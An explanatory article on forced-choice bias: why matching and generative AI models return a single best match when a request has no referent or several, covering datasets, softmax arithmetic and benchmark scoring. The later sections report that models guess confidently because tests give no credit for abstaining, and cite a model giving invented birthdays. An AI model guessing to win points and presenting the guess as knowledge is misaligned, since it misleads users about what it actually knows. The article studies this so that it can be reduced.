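# Forced-choice bias: why AI models return a best match when a request has no single answer

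## What is a forced choice, and when is a request unclear?

Many AI systems take a description in ordinary words and look for the thing it fits, such as an object in a photograph or a button on a screen. Such a system makes a *forced choice* when it returns one candidate because its output format, training or scoring makes any other outcome unusual. This is harmless when exactly one thing fits the description, but it causes errors when nothing fits or when several things fit equally well. The answer looks the same in every case, so the user may be unable to tell that anything went wrong.

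### The red mug

As an example, a household robot works from a photograph of a kitchen counter and receives the request "hand me the red mug". The request stays the same throughout, and only the photograph changes.

Suppose the counter holds one red mug and several white ones. The robot should hand over the red one. If it replies "I see no red mug", or asks which one the person means, it makes a *false rejection*, which means failing to give a correct answer when one exists.

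Now suppose there are three red mugs. This makes the request an *ambiguous request*, one whose description fits two or more things equally well. The robot can ask which mug the person means (*clarification*) or point out all three and let the person choose (*enumeration*). It might also find a clue elsewhere, such as in what the person said a minute ago. If all three mugs are clean and the person only wants coffee, any mug will do, and bringing the nearest one is better than asking. A single answer to an ambiguous request can therefore be reasonable, but it risks being the wrong one, and how much that matters depends on how the mugs differ, for example whether one of them has somebody else's tea in it.

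If there is no red mug on the counter, a request for one is an *absent-referent request*. The robot should say that there is none, a reply called a *rejection*. A helpful robot would add that it sees an orange mug. Donnellan (1966) observed in *Reference and Definite Descriptions* that people use descriptions to refer to what they wish to talk about, and the person may have meant the orange mug but got the colour wrong. If the robot hands it over without comment, the person has to discover the mismatch alone.

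In the last version, the photograph is dark and a cupboard door hides half the counter. There may be one red mug, several, or none. Answering "there is none" would be as unfounded as picking out a dim shape. The sensible reply is "I cannot tell", followed by a better look, perhaps with a lamp or from a step to the left. This is an *undecidable request*. The problem is the poor view, whereas in the pictures with three mugs and with none, a clear view shows that the request has no single answer.

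The *referent* of an expression is the thing it refers to, and *grounding* is the task of finding that thing, usually as a box or a point in an image. A *matching model* scores existing candidates (boxes, documents, buttons) against the request and returns the one with the highest score. A *generative model* produces its answer piece by piece, and for a grounding task that answer may be the coordinates of a box, written as numbers. *Abstention* is any response that withholds a single answer, whether "none", "I cannot tell" or a refusal to choose.

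The phrase "forced choice" comes from psychophysics, the experimental study of how physical stimuli relate to perception. In a typical experiment, the researcher plays a very faint tone in one of two short intervals, and the listener must say which one. The researcher doesn't allow "don't know" as an answer because cautious and bold listeners differ in how readily they report a tone, and that difference would distort the measurement of hearing. A listener who hears nothing must guess and will be right half the time, so a score reliably above half is evidence of hearing.

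The design works because the researcher knows that one interval contains the tone. Nobody has given the robot such a guarantee about the mug.

### Why "the" promises exactly one thing

The word "the" in a request does provide something like a guarantee that exactly one thing fits the description. Bertrand Russell wrote in *On Denoting* (1905) that "the", "when it is strictly used, involves uniqueness". His example was "the father of Charles II. was executed", which on his analysis asserts that someone begat Charles II, that nobody else did, and that this person was executed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the general form into distinct claims, which for "the red mug is chipped" would be that there is a red mug, that there is at most one, and that whatever is a red mug is chipped. The first claim is false if the counter is empty, and the second is false if there are three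 red mugs on it. In either case, Russell considers the whole statement false.

P. F. Strawson disagreed in 1950. In his view, someone who says "the king of France is wise" implies that there is a king of France but does not state it. If there is no king, the speaker has failed to refer to anyone, so the statement is neither true nor false (S. Marc Cohen, *Strawson*, lecture notes, 2008). Philosophers now call such a background condition a *presupposition*. Strawson himself wrote "implies" in 1950, and Moldovan's *The Real Problem with Uniqueness* traces "presupposing" to his later work.

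The world contains many tables, yet people truthfully say "the table is covered with books", which is a problem for Russell. He replied in 1957 that he was concerned only with complete descriptions, such as "the king of France in 1905". Moldovan recounts that Russell's defenders use context to complete the others, so that "the table" is short for "the table in this room", or for the table the speaker has in mind. The robot has to interpret its request in the same way. "The red mug" means the red mug on this counter, and there should be only one in the photograph.

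Sometimes the context does not supply enough information to pick out one object. Moldovan discusses a case Murali Ramachandran published in 1993, in which a room holds several tables, some covered with books, and a speaker says "the table is covered with books" with no particular table in mind. Ramachandran held that listeners would find this unintelligible rather than false. Kent Bach replied on Russell's behalf that listeners notice at once that the description is incomplete and never work out what the sentence literally says. The picture with three mugs is similar, except that the person asking probably wants a particular mug. It is even closer to a case of Moldovan's own, in which a speaker in the hallway outside a closed room assumes, on general grounds, that it contains one table. Someone who calls for the red mug from the next room may likewise not know that there are three.

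An order is neither true nor false, so the robot does not have to settle Russell and Strawson's disagreement about truth and falsity. Both accept the point that matters for grounding, which is that a speaker who says "the red mug" commits to there being exactly one in the relevant range, whether by asserting it or by presupposing it. That gives a listener some reason to look harder for a single candidate before giving up, but a clear view of three red mugs outweighs it.

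*RACQUET* (Testoni, Plank and Fernández, 2024) is a set of ambiguous questions about images, used to test AI models. The ambiguity usually comes from a singular "the" before a noun that fits several things in view, as in "What color is the bus?" when the photograph shows three buses. People mostly respond to such questions by asking which one is meant or by describing several. Testoni and colleagues note that a person with a visual impairment may ask such a question without knowing how many buses there are, and that a model may lack the earlier conversation that would have shown which bus was meant.

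### Datasets with one target per expression

For about a decade, this problem almost never appeared in the standard tests of grounding because of how their data was collected. The first large collection for natural photographs, ReferItGame, held 130,525 expressions for 96,654 objects. The survey *Referring Expression Comprehension* (2020) points out a weakness in it: some images contained only one object of a given class, so a very short expression was enough for a player to be understood. Researchers building the next datasets therefore looked for crowded pictures.

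*Modeling Context in Referring Expressions* (2016) describes how the two-player game produced RefCOCO and RefCOCO+. The first player sees a photograph with one object outlined and writes an expression for it. The second player sees the photograph and the expression, without the outline, and clicks on the object. If the click is right, both score points and swap roles. If it is wrong, they get a new object and image. Every image contains at least two objects of the same category, and the average is 3.9. RefCOCO has 142,209 expressions for 50,000 objects, averaging 3.61 words each. RefCOCO+ is about as large, but its players could not use location words, so they could write "man in the yellow polka-dotted shirt" but not "second man from the left". The paper gives "the spotted giraffe" as an example of a bad expression for a picture of three giraffes, because all three are spotted.

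Mao, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *Generation and Comprehension of Unambiguous Object Descriptions*, collected the third dataset in the family, now known as RefCOCOg, without a game. They chose images with two to four objects of one type and asked paid workers to write a unique description of a highlighted object. Other workers then read the description and clicked on the object they thought it described. If the click fell outside the highlighted object's outline, the description was discarded and someone wrote another, for up to three rounds. These descriptions are longer, at 8.43 words on average.

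The dataset makers chose scenes in which ambiguity was a real risk, then used the second person's click to filter out ambiguous expressions. Some probably survived, because a worker who reads "the spotted giraffe" and guesses will click the intended animal one time in three. Annotators had no reason to describe something absent from the scene, since every expression began with an outlined object.

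A model trained and tested on such data can behave as if the uniqueness presupposition always holds. For example, Mao and colleagues' system ranked candidate boxes and returned the most probable one. When they typed "the woman in white" for a picture without such a woman, it selected a woman in black. They explained that the model "cannot handle the case where the object is not present", and added that its guess was reasonable.

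Later datasets relaxed the format. According to *AMLRIS* (2026), gRefCOCO contains 278,232 expressions, of which 80,022 (about 29%) have several targets and 32,202 (about 12%) have none. An expression with several targets need not be ambiguous, since "the two mugs on the left" can name the only such pair. *GroundingME* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares its benchmark with seven earlier entries and lists only Ref-ZOM as having descriptions that fit nothing, though the comparison omits gRefCOCO. Of the benchmark's own 1,005 items, 201 have such descriptions. For the rest, annotators had to make sure that each description fits exactly one object, so the picture with three red mugs has no counterpart there either.

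### How a box earns its mark

The usual score, like the data, is based on one true box per request. Mao and colleagues counted a predicted box as correct if the area it shared with the true box was more than half of the total area covered by the two boxes. The share of predictions that pass is called *Accuracy@0.5*. Li and colleagues still used this rule ten years later.

Suppose the true box around the mug is 100 pixels wide and 100 high, and the model draws a box of the same size 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels and together cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000. The ratio is 8,000 / 12,000, or about 0.67, so the prediction counts as correct. With an error of 40 pixels, the shared area falls to 6,000 and the joint area grows to 14,000, which gives 0.43, and the prediction fails. The limit for boxes of this size is an error of one third of the width,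 so the rule tolerates fairly large errors in the mug's position.

The test makes no allowance for abstention. If the picture shows three similar mugs and the annotator marked one of them as the target, a model that picks a mug at random will score one third on average, while a model that replies "which one?" will score zero. If there is no red mug, there is no true box to compare with, and the test needs a separate rule to give credit for "none". This hardly mattered on the RefCOCO datasets, where Li and colleagues report that recent models exceed 90%. A score that high is good evidence that a model can find the one thing that fits, but it doesn't show how the model handles the other three pictures of the counter.

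### Two neighbouring problems

Multiple-choice tests are literal forced choices, and models are known to favour certain letters or positions when answering them. In *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models*, Atabuzzaman, Asgarov and Thomas (2025) gave models an image and four descriptions, only one of them right, and then reversed the order of the letters. On hard questions, where the wrong descriptions closely resembled the right one, LLaVA-v1.5-13B chose the option labelled "A" nearly three times as often as it was correct, regardless of its position. Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct was influenced by both letter and position. On easy questions, both models chose far more evenly.

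This preference resembles a forced choice in that the model chooses on some basis other than the evidence when the evidence doesn't settle the answer. But every question in that study had a right answer among its options, and the bias concerns which option a model falls back on. A model that spread its guesses evenly over the four letters would not have this bias, but it would still be making forced choices if all four descriptions were wrong. The two faults therefore need separate tests. Shuffling the options exposes a preference for a letter, while removing the correct option shows whether the model can decline to answer.

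*Hallucination* is the wider term for output that the input or the facts do not support, such as an invented citation or a caption that mentions a dog that isn't in the photo. A robot that presents an orange mug as the red one arguably hallucinates. If it instead picks one of three red mugs, it isn't hallucinating, because the mug is real and red. Its only mistake is to assume the person meant that one, and a check that only compares the answer with the picture would miss this mistake.

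Papers on models use various names for this behaviour. Testoni and colleagues call it overconfidence, while Li and colleagues name the skill that models lack, which is rejection. Neither word covers the whole problem. "Overconfidence" suggests that the model has misjudged its own certainty, which is separate from whether it had any way to express doubt. "Rejection" fits the case where the counter is empty, but it is the wrong response when there are three red mugs.

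## Why does a matching model return something for every query?

A matching model returns the candidate with the highest score, and there is always one if there are any candidates. The model returns something whether the counter holds one red mug, three or none. A designer can add a check that the best candidate is good enough, but the basic procedure works without one, and the usual training method does little to make the scores reliable enough for such a check.

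### From a description to a choice

Suppose the robot's software has already drawn a box around every object on the counter. Each box is a candidate. An *encoder*, a neural network that turns its input into a list of numbers called an *embedding*, processes the request, and a second encoder processes each box. Training adjusts the encoders until a description and the thing it fits have embeddings that point in roughly the same direction.

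The model compares directions using the *cosine similarity*. For a request q and a candidate c_j, this is

cos(q, c_j) = (q · c_j) / (length of q × length of c_j)

where q · c_j means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The result is 1 if the two embeddings point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

The model then divides each cosine by a small positive number called the *temperature*, τ:

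s_j = cos(q, c_j) / τ

A function called *softmax* turns the resulting scores into positive numbers that add up to one, so that they look like probabilities. With M candidates, the formula is

p_j = exp(s_j) / (exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + … + exp(s_M))

Finally, the model returns the candidate with the largest p_j, an operation known as *argmax*.

Dividing by the temperature and applying the softmax don't change the order of the candidates, so the one with the highest cosine is selected at any temperature. The temperature only affects how far its probability exceeds the others. Ma, Yan and Wu (2026), in *Where Does Proposal Selection Fail?*, built a selector of this kind and learned the temperature during training, arriving at about 0.017. For CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) gives the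 score as 100 times the cosine, which is equivalent to a temperature of 0.01.

### Why a poor match can get 85%

Suppose the temperature is 0.017 and there are two mugs on a counter, one red and one orange. The red mug has a cosine similarity of 0.46 with the request, and the orange one has 0.43. Dividing by 0.017 gives scores of 27.06 and 25.29, a difference of 1.76. Since exp(1.76) is about 5.8, the red mug gets 5.8 times the weight of the orange one, or a probability of about 85%.

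If we replace the mugs with a kettle and a sponge, whose cosines with "the red mug" are 0.08 and 0.05, the scores fall to 4.71 and 2.94. The difference between them is still 1.76, so the kettle also gets about 85%.

This is a general property of softmax. Adding the same amount a to every score multiplies every exponential by exp(a), which cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Only the differences between scores remain. The 85% therefore compares the two candidates with each other and doesn't measure whether either one fits. It also depends on the temperature. At CLIP's temperature of 0.01, the same gap of 0.03 would give about 95%.

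Two equally good matches cause a different problem. If two red mugs both have a cosine of 0.46, each gets 50%. That split is a reasonable sign of ambiguity, but argmax discards it and returns one mug, so the choice depends on a rule unrelated to the request. *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (2026) specifies that when two documents have exactly the same score, the one whose identifier comes first in dictionary order ranks higher, so document "10" comes ahead of document "9". This makes the results repeatable, which is useful in an experiment.

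Exact ties are rare in photographs. One mug might catch slightly more light and score 0.461, while the other scores 0.460. Softmax turns these scores into 51% and 49%, and the robot fetches the better-lit mug.

Detectors often draw several overlapping boxes around the same object, which makes it harder for a designer to detect ambiguity from the probabilities before argmax discards them. In Ma and colleagues' tests, about half of the selector's correct answers were boxes on the right object that were not the best fit available. An even split in probability can therefore mean two mugs or two boxes around one mug, and the designer has to merge the overlapping boxes to tell which.

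### Training that always has a right answer

The usual way to train such a model is with a *contrastive loss*. The loss is a number that training tries to make small. Each training example has a request, a candidate that fits it and a set of others that count as wrong, known as negatives. If s₊ is the score of the right candidate, the loss is

L = −log [ exp(s₊) / (exp(s₊) + the sum of exp(s) over the negatives) ]

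The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that softmax gives to the right candidate. *Does Generative Retrieval Overcome the Limitations of Dense Retrieval?* (2025) describes how training for document search pushes the right document's score above those of the negatives in the current pool. The absolute score doesn't affect the loss. Cosines of 0.46 and 0.43 give a loss of 0.16, and so do 0.08 and 0.05, because the gap is the same. If the gap grows to 0.10, the loss drops below 0.003, and separating the candidates further would barely reduce it.

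CLIP is trained with a loss that runs in both directions (*CLIPure*, 2025). Given a batch of N images with their captions, the model has to match each image to its own caption among the N, and each caption to its own image. Together, the two halves of the loss restrict the cosine scores a little, because adding the same amount to all of one image's scores leaves the first half unchanged but affects the second, where that image competes with the others for each caption. But adding the same amount to every score in the batch changes neither half, so no particular score comes to mean "this fits".

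Every image in the batch also has its caption there, so "none of these" is never the right answer during training. The loss counts only one caption as right for each image, even when two captions are identical. If two photographs in a batch both have the caption "a red mug", the two captions have identical embeddings, so neither can get a probability above one half.

Ma and colleagues made training requests without a target by pairing expressions with the wrong photographs. These made up 7,276 of the 24,000 examples in their smaller training set. The selection loss, which trains the model to choose a box, could not use them because it takes the logarithm of the total probability on the correct boxes. When there are no correct boxes, that total is zero and the loss is infinite, whatever the model does. Ma and colleagues therefore computed the selection loss only on requests that had an answer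 among the boxes, and used the requests without a target only to train a separate part that estimates whether the referent is there.

The forced choice exists even before training. Ma and colleagues also ran their untrained selector, with random weights, and made it return its top box. It returned one for every request. Across three random starts, the box was right for 0.7%, 12.2% and 11.5% of requests.

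### Separate scores and a cut-off

The alternative is to score each candidate on its own. Instead of dividing one unit of probability among all the candidates, the model answers a yes-or-no question about each of them, usually with the *sigmoid* function:

p_j = 1 / (1 + exp(−z_j))

Here z_j is the raw score of candidate j, and the formula does not include the other candidates' scores. The system returns every candidate whose p_j exceeds a chosen cut-off. Three red mugs can all score 0.9. On an empty counter, everything can score 0.1, and the system then returns nothing.

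Open-vocabulary detectors, which look for whatever a short phrase names, can return no match. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from Meta that takes a phrase such as "yellow school bus" and outlines every match in an image. Its detector has a set of slots, each of which can propose one object, and it scores how likely each proposed object is to fit the phrase. The model multiplies that score by a separate estimate of whether anything in the image fits. A phrase that fits nothing can serve as an ordinary training example, because the right answer is "no" for every slot. Carion and colleagues included many such phrases, chosen to be hard.

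Applying both rules to the cosines from the earlier examples shows how they differ. The 0.40 cut-off is close to one that Ma and colleagues used in an optional check on their selector's top box.

| Cosines with "the red mug" | Softmax at temperature 0.017 | Argmax returns | A cut-off of 0.40 returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red mug 0.46, orange mug 0.43 | 85% and 15% | the red mug | both mugs |
| Kettle 0.08, sponge 0.05 | 85% and 15% | the kettle | nothing |
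| Two red mugs, both 0.46 | 50% and 50% | one of them, by an arbitrary rule | both mugs |

The cut-off handles the last two counters better and the first one worse, since it accepts the orange mug. Raising it to 0.45 would exclude that mug, but it would also exclude a red mug in poor light with a cosine of 0.42. A single cut-off works well only if a given score means about the same thing for every request and every picture, and the model has to be trained to make that true. Separate scores make an empty result possible but not reliable. Even with a tuned cut-off, the detector Grounding DINO rejected fewer than half of Ma and colleagues' requests for absent objects.

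The forced choice can also come from the final selection step. A common way to adapt a detector for grounding is to keep only its highest-scoring box, which forces a choice even if the detector scores each box separately.

### Labels and documents

CLIP classifies images by the same procedure. The user supplies a list of labels and turns each one into a sentence, such as "This is a dog". CLIP compares the image with every sentence and, as *NegRefine* (2025) describes it, assigns the label with the highest cosine similarity. If the list contains only "dog", "cat" and "horse", a photograph of a fox gets one of those three labels. *CLIPure* follows a common refinement and writes each label into 80 different sentences, such as "a good photo of a dog", which makes the classification more stable but doesn't add a label for the fox.

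Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, tested classifiers and detectors that accept any list of names. The models often gave objects missing from the list one of the names on it. Adding more and more names did not help, and it made the models worse at their ordinary task. The detectors' cut-offs were not enough to prevent the problem. Settings that caught most of the listed objects also let in a great many wrong ones, and settings strict enough to keep those out missed many of the listed objects.

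Another approach is to reject an image when its best label has a low softmax probability. *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection* (2023) gives this as an example of how CLIP can flag images that belong to none of the listed classes. The probability measures how far the best label leads the others, which is only sometimes a good guide to whether it fits the image. By the arithmetic above, at a temperature of 0.017, a cut-off of 70% would accept an image with cosines of only 0.08 and 0.05, because its best label gets 85%. The same cut-off would reject an image that fits two labels well, with cosines of 0.46 for both, since each label gets 50%. The rule works better when an unfamiliar image resembles many labels equally badly, because the probability is then divided among them.

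*From Topology to Retrieval* (2025) defines document search as returning a ranked list of the n most relevant documents, with relevance computed from the embeddings of the query and the document. The system designer chooses n, often written k, and it does not depend on the query. If n is five and twenty documents answer the question, the user gets five of them. If only two do, the other three results don't answer it, and if none does, the user still gets five results.

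A list helps with ambiguous requests because the user can choose among several good matches. It does not help when no document answers the query, because the top of the list looks the same as always. Research on such systems does not necessarily test for this case. *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) defines a robust system as one that maintains its ranking performance on unfamiliar or hostile data, which does not obviously count returning an empty list as a success.

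### Choosing among 300 boxes

A grounding system can return the wrong box because its candidates didn't include a suitable one or because it chose the wrong candidate. Ma and colleagues designed their study to distinguish these causes. They ran Grounding DINO with a fixed list of 80 everyday categories and kept its 300 highest-scoring boxes for each image, whatever the request. On the RefCOCO datasets, at least 99.8% of requests had a suitable box among the 300, meaning one that passes the usual overlap test, so nearly every error came from choosing the wrong box.

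They encoded the request with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text. They gave it the photograph and the description and took its internal state at the point where its answer would begin. A small trained network mapped this state and the features of each box into a shared space, computed the cosine between the request and each box, and returned the box with the highest cosine.

This arrangement returns a box for every query, and it can return any of the 300. Every embedding has length one, so its cosine is 1 with itself and lower with any different embedding. A query with the same embedding as a box would therefore rank that box first.

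With the smaller training set, the selector ranked a correct box first for 79% of RefCOCOg requests and in the top five for 96%, so most of its errors came from misordering the top few boxes. In about two fifths of all errors, a correct box was second. When a correct box was in the top five but not first, roughly half of the first-ranked boxes were loosely drawn and partly covered the right object, and the rest were on something else.

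The model made more errors when more of the candidates were alike. On the validation images, its error rate was 19% when the picture held one other object of the same category and 27% when it held three or more. In a related run, the right box's cosine similarity was typically only about 0.05 higher than the best wrong box's, or about 3 points after division by the temperature.

The difference between 79% and 96% gives some idea of what is lost by returning a single box, but it overstates how useful a list would be, because the top five often included several boxes around one object and a user would still have had to pick the right one. Ma and colleagues gave that job to Qwen2.5-VL itself. When they listed the top five boxes in the prompt and asked which one matched, the model scored 76%, slightly worse than the selector's first choice. After training on the same examples as the selector,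 it reached 88%.

Ma and colleagues' selector did far worse on GroundingME, a benchmark by Li and colleagues with high-resolution pictures and more demanding descriptions. A suitable box was available for 79% of the 804 requests that have a referent, but the selector chose one for only 5.5%. Ma and colleagues then replaced each request's embedding with that of a different request, which should ruin the selector's accuracy if it uses the request.

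| Test set and selector | With the right request | With another request | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCOg, smaller training set | 0.788 | 0.284 | 0.50 |
| RefCOCOg, full training set | 0.840 | 0.294 | 0.55 |
| GroundingME, smaller training set | 0.055 | 0.038 | 0.02 |
| GroundingME, full training set | 0.051 | 0.037 | 0.01 |

The request clearly matters on RefCOCOg, but replacing it makes little difference on GroundingME, where Ma and colleagues conclude that the selector falls back on a general preference for certain kinds of region. Such a preference can look like skill when the correct regions happen to be of those kinds. Grounding DINO's highest-scoring box, chosen without using the request, is correct for 30% of RefCOCOg requests and 4% of GroundingME requests. Those figures are close to the selector's accuracy when it is given the wrong request.

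The comparison of losses exaggerates the contrast, since a selector that is right 5.5% of the time has little accuracy to lose. In relative terms, the wrong request removes about 64% of the accuracy on RefCOCOg and 30% on GroundingME, so the right request still helps somewhat on GroundingME. Accuracy also measures the request's influence only indirectly, because it doesn't change when the selector switches from one wrong box to another. However, the ranking of the boxes supports Ma and colleagues' interpretation. On GroundingME, the first suitable box typically ranked 16th or 19th in the selector's order, depending on the training set, compared with 11th in the detector's order, which ignores the request.

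They also checked some simpler explanations. Giving Qwen2.5-VL full-resolution pictures did not help, and the selector did poorly even on large objects. The requests were hard but not impossible, since Qwen2.5-VL found the right object for 24% of them when it wrote out a bounding box itself.

The wrong request in this experiment is close to an absent-referent request, because it usually describes something in a different picture. The selector still returned a box for it. When the requested thing does exist, the box is at least decent evidence about what the person asked for on familiar pictures, but very weak evidence on GroundingME.

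More varied training might reduce this fallback. Ma and colleagues found a similar drop on another benchmark, Ref-L4, for pictures from a source that was not in the selector's training data. Adding half of those pictures to the training data raised accuracy on the other half from 24% to 47%. More varied training would improve the choice among the boxes, but argmax would still return one of them when none fits.

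## Why does a generative model commit to one answer?

A generative model writes its answer one *token* (a word, part of a word or a single digit) at a time. A model that can write the coordinates of a box can also write "none" or "which one?", so it isn't forced to pick the highest-scoring item from a fixed list. It still tends to give one answer. Researchers have blamed the output format, the way each token is selected, the way tests are scored and the human ratings that developers use in training. The evidence for these causes varies widely, and some are supported by little more than plausible arguments.

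### Formats with no room for "none"

Models that operate computers have to find buttons and fields in a screenshot. Li, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *GoClick*, define this task as a function:

c = g(I, L; φ)

Here I is the screenshot, L is the description, φ stands for the model's learned parameters and c is the answer, either four numbers for the corners of a box or two for its centre. A function returns a value for every input, and none of the possible values of c means "not on this screen". Each of the 3.8 million examples in the final training set likewise consists of a screenshot, a description and a set of coordinates.

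GoClick is small enough to run on a phone, partly because its designers wanted it to predict coordinates, not hold a conversation. In one arrangement, a larger model such as GPT-4o plans the steps of a task and GoClick locates each thing to click. If a step calls for a button that isn't on the screen, GoClick's output format has no way to indicate that the button is missing.

The wording of a prompt can favour an answer even when the output format lets the model report that there is no match. *T2T Technical Report* (Xie, Fei and colleagues, 2026) describes software that turns video tutorials into training data for computer-operating models. At one stage, a model looks for the control that the presenter clicked and returns a flag for whether it is present, a point on the screen and a confidence between 0 and 1. In the first pass, Xie and colleagues instruct the model to prefer "present" if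 there is a plausible match and to "give your best-guess point".

They chose this wording to miss few real targets, and they added checks to catch bad guesses. If the confidence is below 0.6, a second model checks whether a small crop around the point shows the target. If it doesn't, or if the first pass found nothing, the original model tries again. This time it reasons before answering, and its prompt describes "false" as "a normal, expected answer". If it again finds nothing, the software drops the click from the data. A wrong point with a confidence of 0.6 or more skips these checks, so they only work if the model is less confident when the target is absent. Because the later pass changes both the wording and the amount of reasoning, comparing the two passes would not show how much the wording matters.

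Xie and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on about 350,000 of the resulting examples to produce T2T-8B. They tested both models on OSWorld-G, a set of 564 screen-grounding requests, 54 of which are for something that isn't on the screen. The original model rejected 3 of the 54 and T2T-8B rejected none. They link this to their training mixture, which left out the absent-target examples their software had collected.

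However, the two versions also had different prompts. The original model's list of actions included "answer" and "terminate", and it could use "terminate" to report failure. T2T-8B had to output exactly one mouse action. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the missing examples from that of the missing options, and a difference of three requests could easily be chance. It does show that allowing a model to decline isn't enough to make it do so, since the original model almost never used that option.

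### How one answer hides three mugs

Suppose three red mugs are in view, and the robot's model gives a probability of 0.34 to a box around the left one and 0.33 to a box around each of the others. *Decoding* is the procedure that turns such probabilities into text. Like a matching model, a generative model divides its scores by a temperature before applying the softmax. When developers set the temperature to zero, the software takes the most probable token at every step.

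If the three boxes begin with the digits 1, 4 and 7, the first digit determines which mug the model selects. Once the model has written 1, the remaining digits are nearly certain, because they only have to complete the box around the left mug. Xie and colleagues ran all their evaluations at temperature zero, where asking again produces the same box. A user could mistake that consistency for confidence.

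At a temperature of one, the software instead draws each token at random according to its probability. Each run would still show only one mug, but two independent runs would agree on a mug about one time in three, and three runs about one time in nine.

The order of the tokens can also make a clarifying question less likely. Suppose the model gives 28% to asking "which one?" and 24% to each of the three mugs. Asking is the most probable single response, but the box for each mug opens with the same bracket, so the first token is a bracket with 72% probability and "which" with 28%. At temperature zero the software picks the bracket, and the model can then only choose a mug. This can also happen when a model controls a screen, because the command for a click begins the same way whatever the target.

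All of this follows from the arithmetic, but only experiments can establish whether real models divide their probability this way. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a small example with facts instead of boxes. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in the autumn. Any one of these dates alone would have looked like something the model remembered.

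*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of the paper, reports a larger test. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered 4,326 short factual questions twice. Each model then judged whether its own two answers were consistent, and the system abstained if they weren't. This reduced the number of wrong answers for every model, so the disagreement that a single answer hides can be used to catch at least some errors. It also reduced the number of right answers, because the system sometimes abstained when the first answer was correct.

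The method would have limits in the mug example. With three equally likely mugs, the two answers would agree by chance one time in three, and the robot would then fetch a mug without asking. If there is no red mug and the model picks the orange one every time, the two answers would always agree and the check would miss the error.

### When guessing pays

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, and deducts c points for a wrong answer. If a model's best answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

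p × 1 − (1 − p) × c

Answering is better than abstaining when this is greater than zero, which means that p must be greater than (1 − p) × c. Rearranging gives

p > c / (1 + c)

If the annotator has marked one of three identical red mugs as the target, p is one third. The table shows how the penalty changes the decision.

| Penalty for a wrong answer, c | Answer only if p is above | Expected score for guessing among three mugs |
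|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.33 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −1.67 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −5.67 |

Accuracy@0.5 corresponds to the first row, so any chance of being right makes guessing worthwhile.

C. K. Chow published the general rule in a 1970 paper on pattern recognition. A machine that sorts patterns into classes should choose the most probable class if its probability is high enough, and otherwise "reject" the pattern, which here means abstaining for any reason, not only because nothing fits. The cut-off depends on the scores for an error, a rejection and a correct decision. With the scores above, it is c / (1 + c). The rule gives the best possible trade-off between errors and rejections only if the machine's probabilities are accurate. For example, a penalty of 9 puts the cut-off at 90%, so a model that gives 95% to one of three identical mugs will still guess.

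The reply "there is none" can be a right answer. If a test gives a point for it when it is true, a model should say it whenever it is more probable than the best box, even if wrong answers carry no penalty. It is never true on the RefCOCO datasets. On OSWorld-G it is true for just under 10% of requests, so a model that never says it can lose at most 10 percentage points. When T2T-8B lost its three rejections, this lowered its score by only about half a point. Its overall accuracy still rose from 56.9% to 61.5% because it located more of the things that were there. A developer comparing those two totals would have no reason to suspect that the model had stopped rejecting anything.

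### The argument about exams

Kalai and colleagues use this incentive to explain why language models still hallucinate after training meant to prevent it. They compare the models to students taking an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. They prove that under right-or-wrong marking, abstaining is never the best response, however uncertain a model is about the correct answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10, and they suspect that it could also score "I don't know" below a fair answer with invented details.

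OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5-mini illustrate the effect on the factual questions from the two-answer test. The o4-mini model answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained more often and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower. When Kalai and colleagues stated the marking rules in each question, GPT-5-mini became the more accurate of the two.

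Stating the rules is also the remedy the paper proposes. A question might come with the instruction to answer only if the model is more than 75% sure, because a mistake loses 3 points. (The 2025 version of the paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but its formula gives 3.) A single model could then guess when guessing is harmless and otherwise decline to answer.

The other half of their argument concerns *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict the text in a very large collection. A model could avoid errors by always writing "I don't know", but it would then be very bad at predicting text. Kalai and colleagues show that producing only valid statements is in a sense harder than telling valid statements from invalid ones. In simplified form, a model's error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate when sorting statements into valid and invalid. Statements about facts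 that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, are particularly hard to sort. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains many examples of "I don't know" and no errors.

This half is less relevant to the robot, because the photograph shows whether there is a red mug on the counter and the model doesn't have to remember it. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their framework also leaves out ambiguous requests. Their example is a person who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobiles. Nobody could tell that the answer was wrong from the question and reply alone, and the same is true of a box around one of three red mugs. The incentive to guess still applies to the mugs, because a box earns the point only if it matches the annotator's mark.

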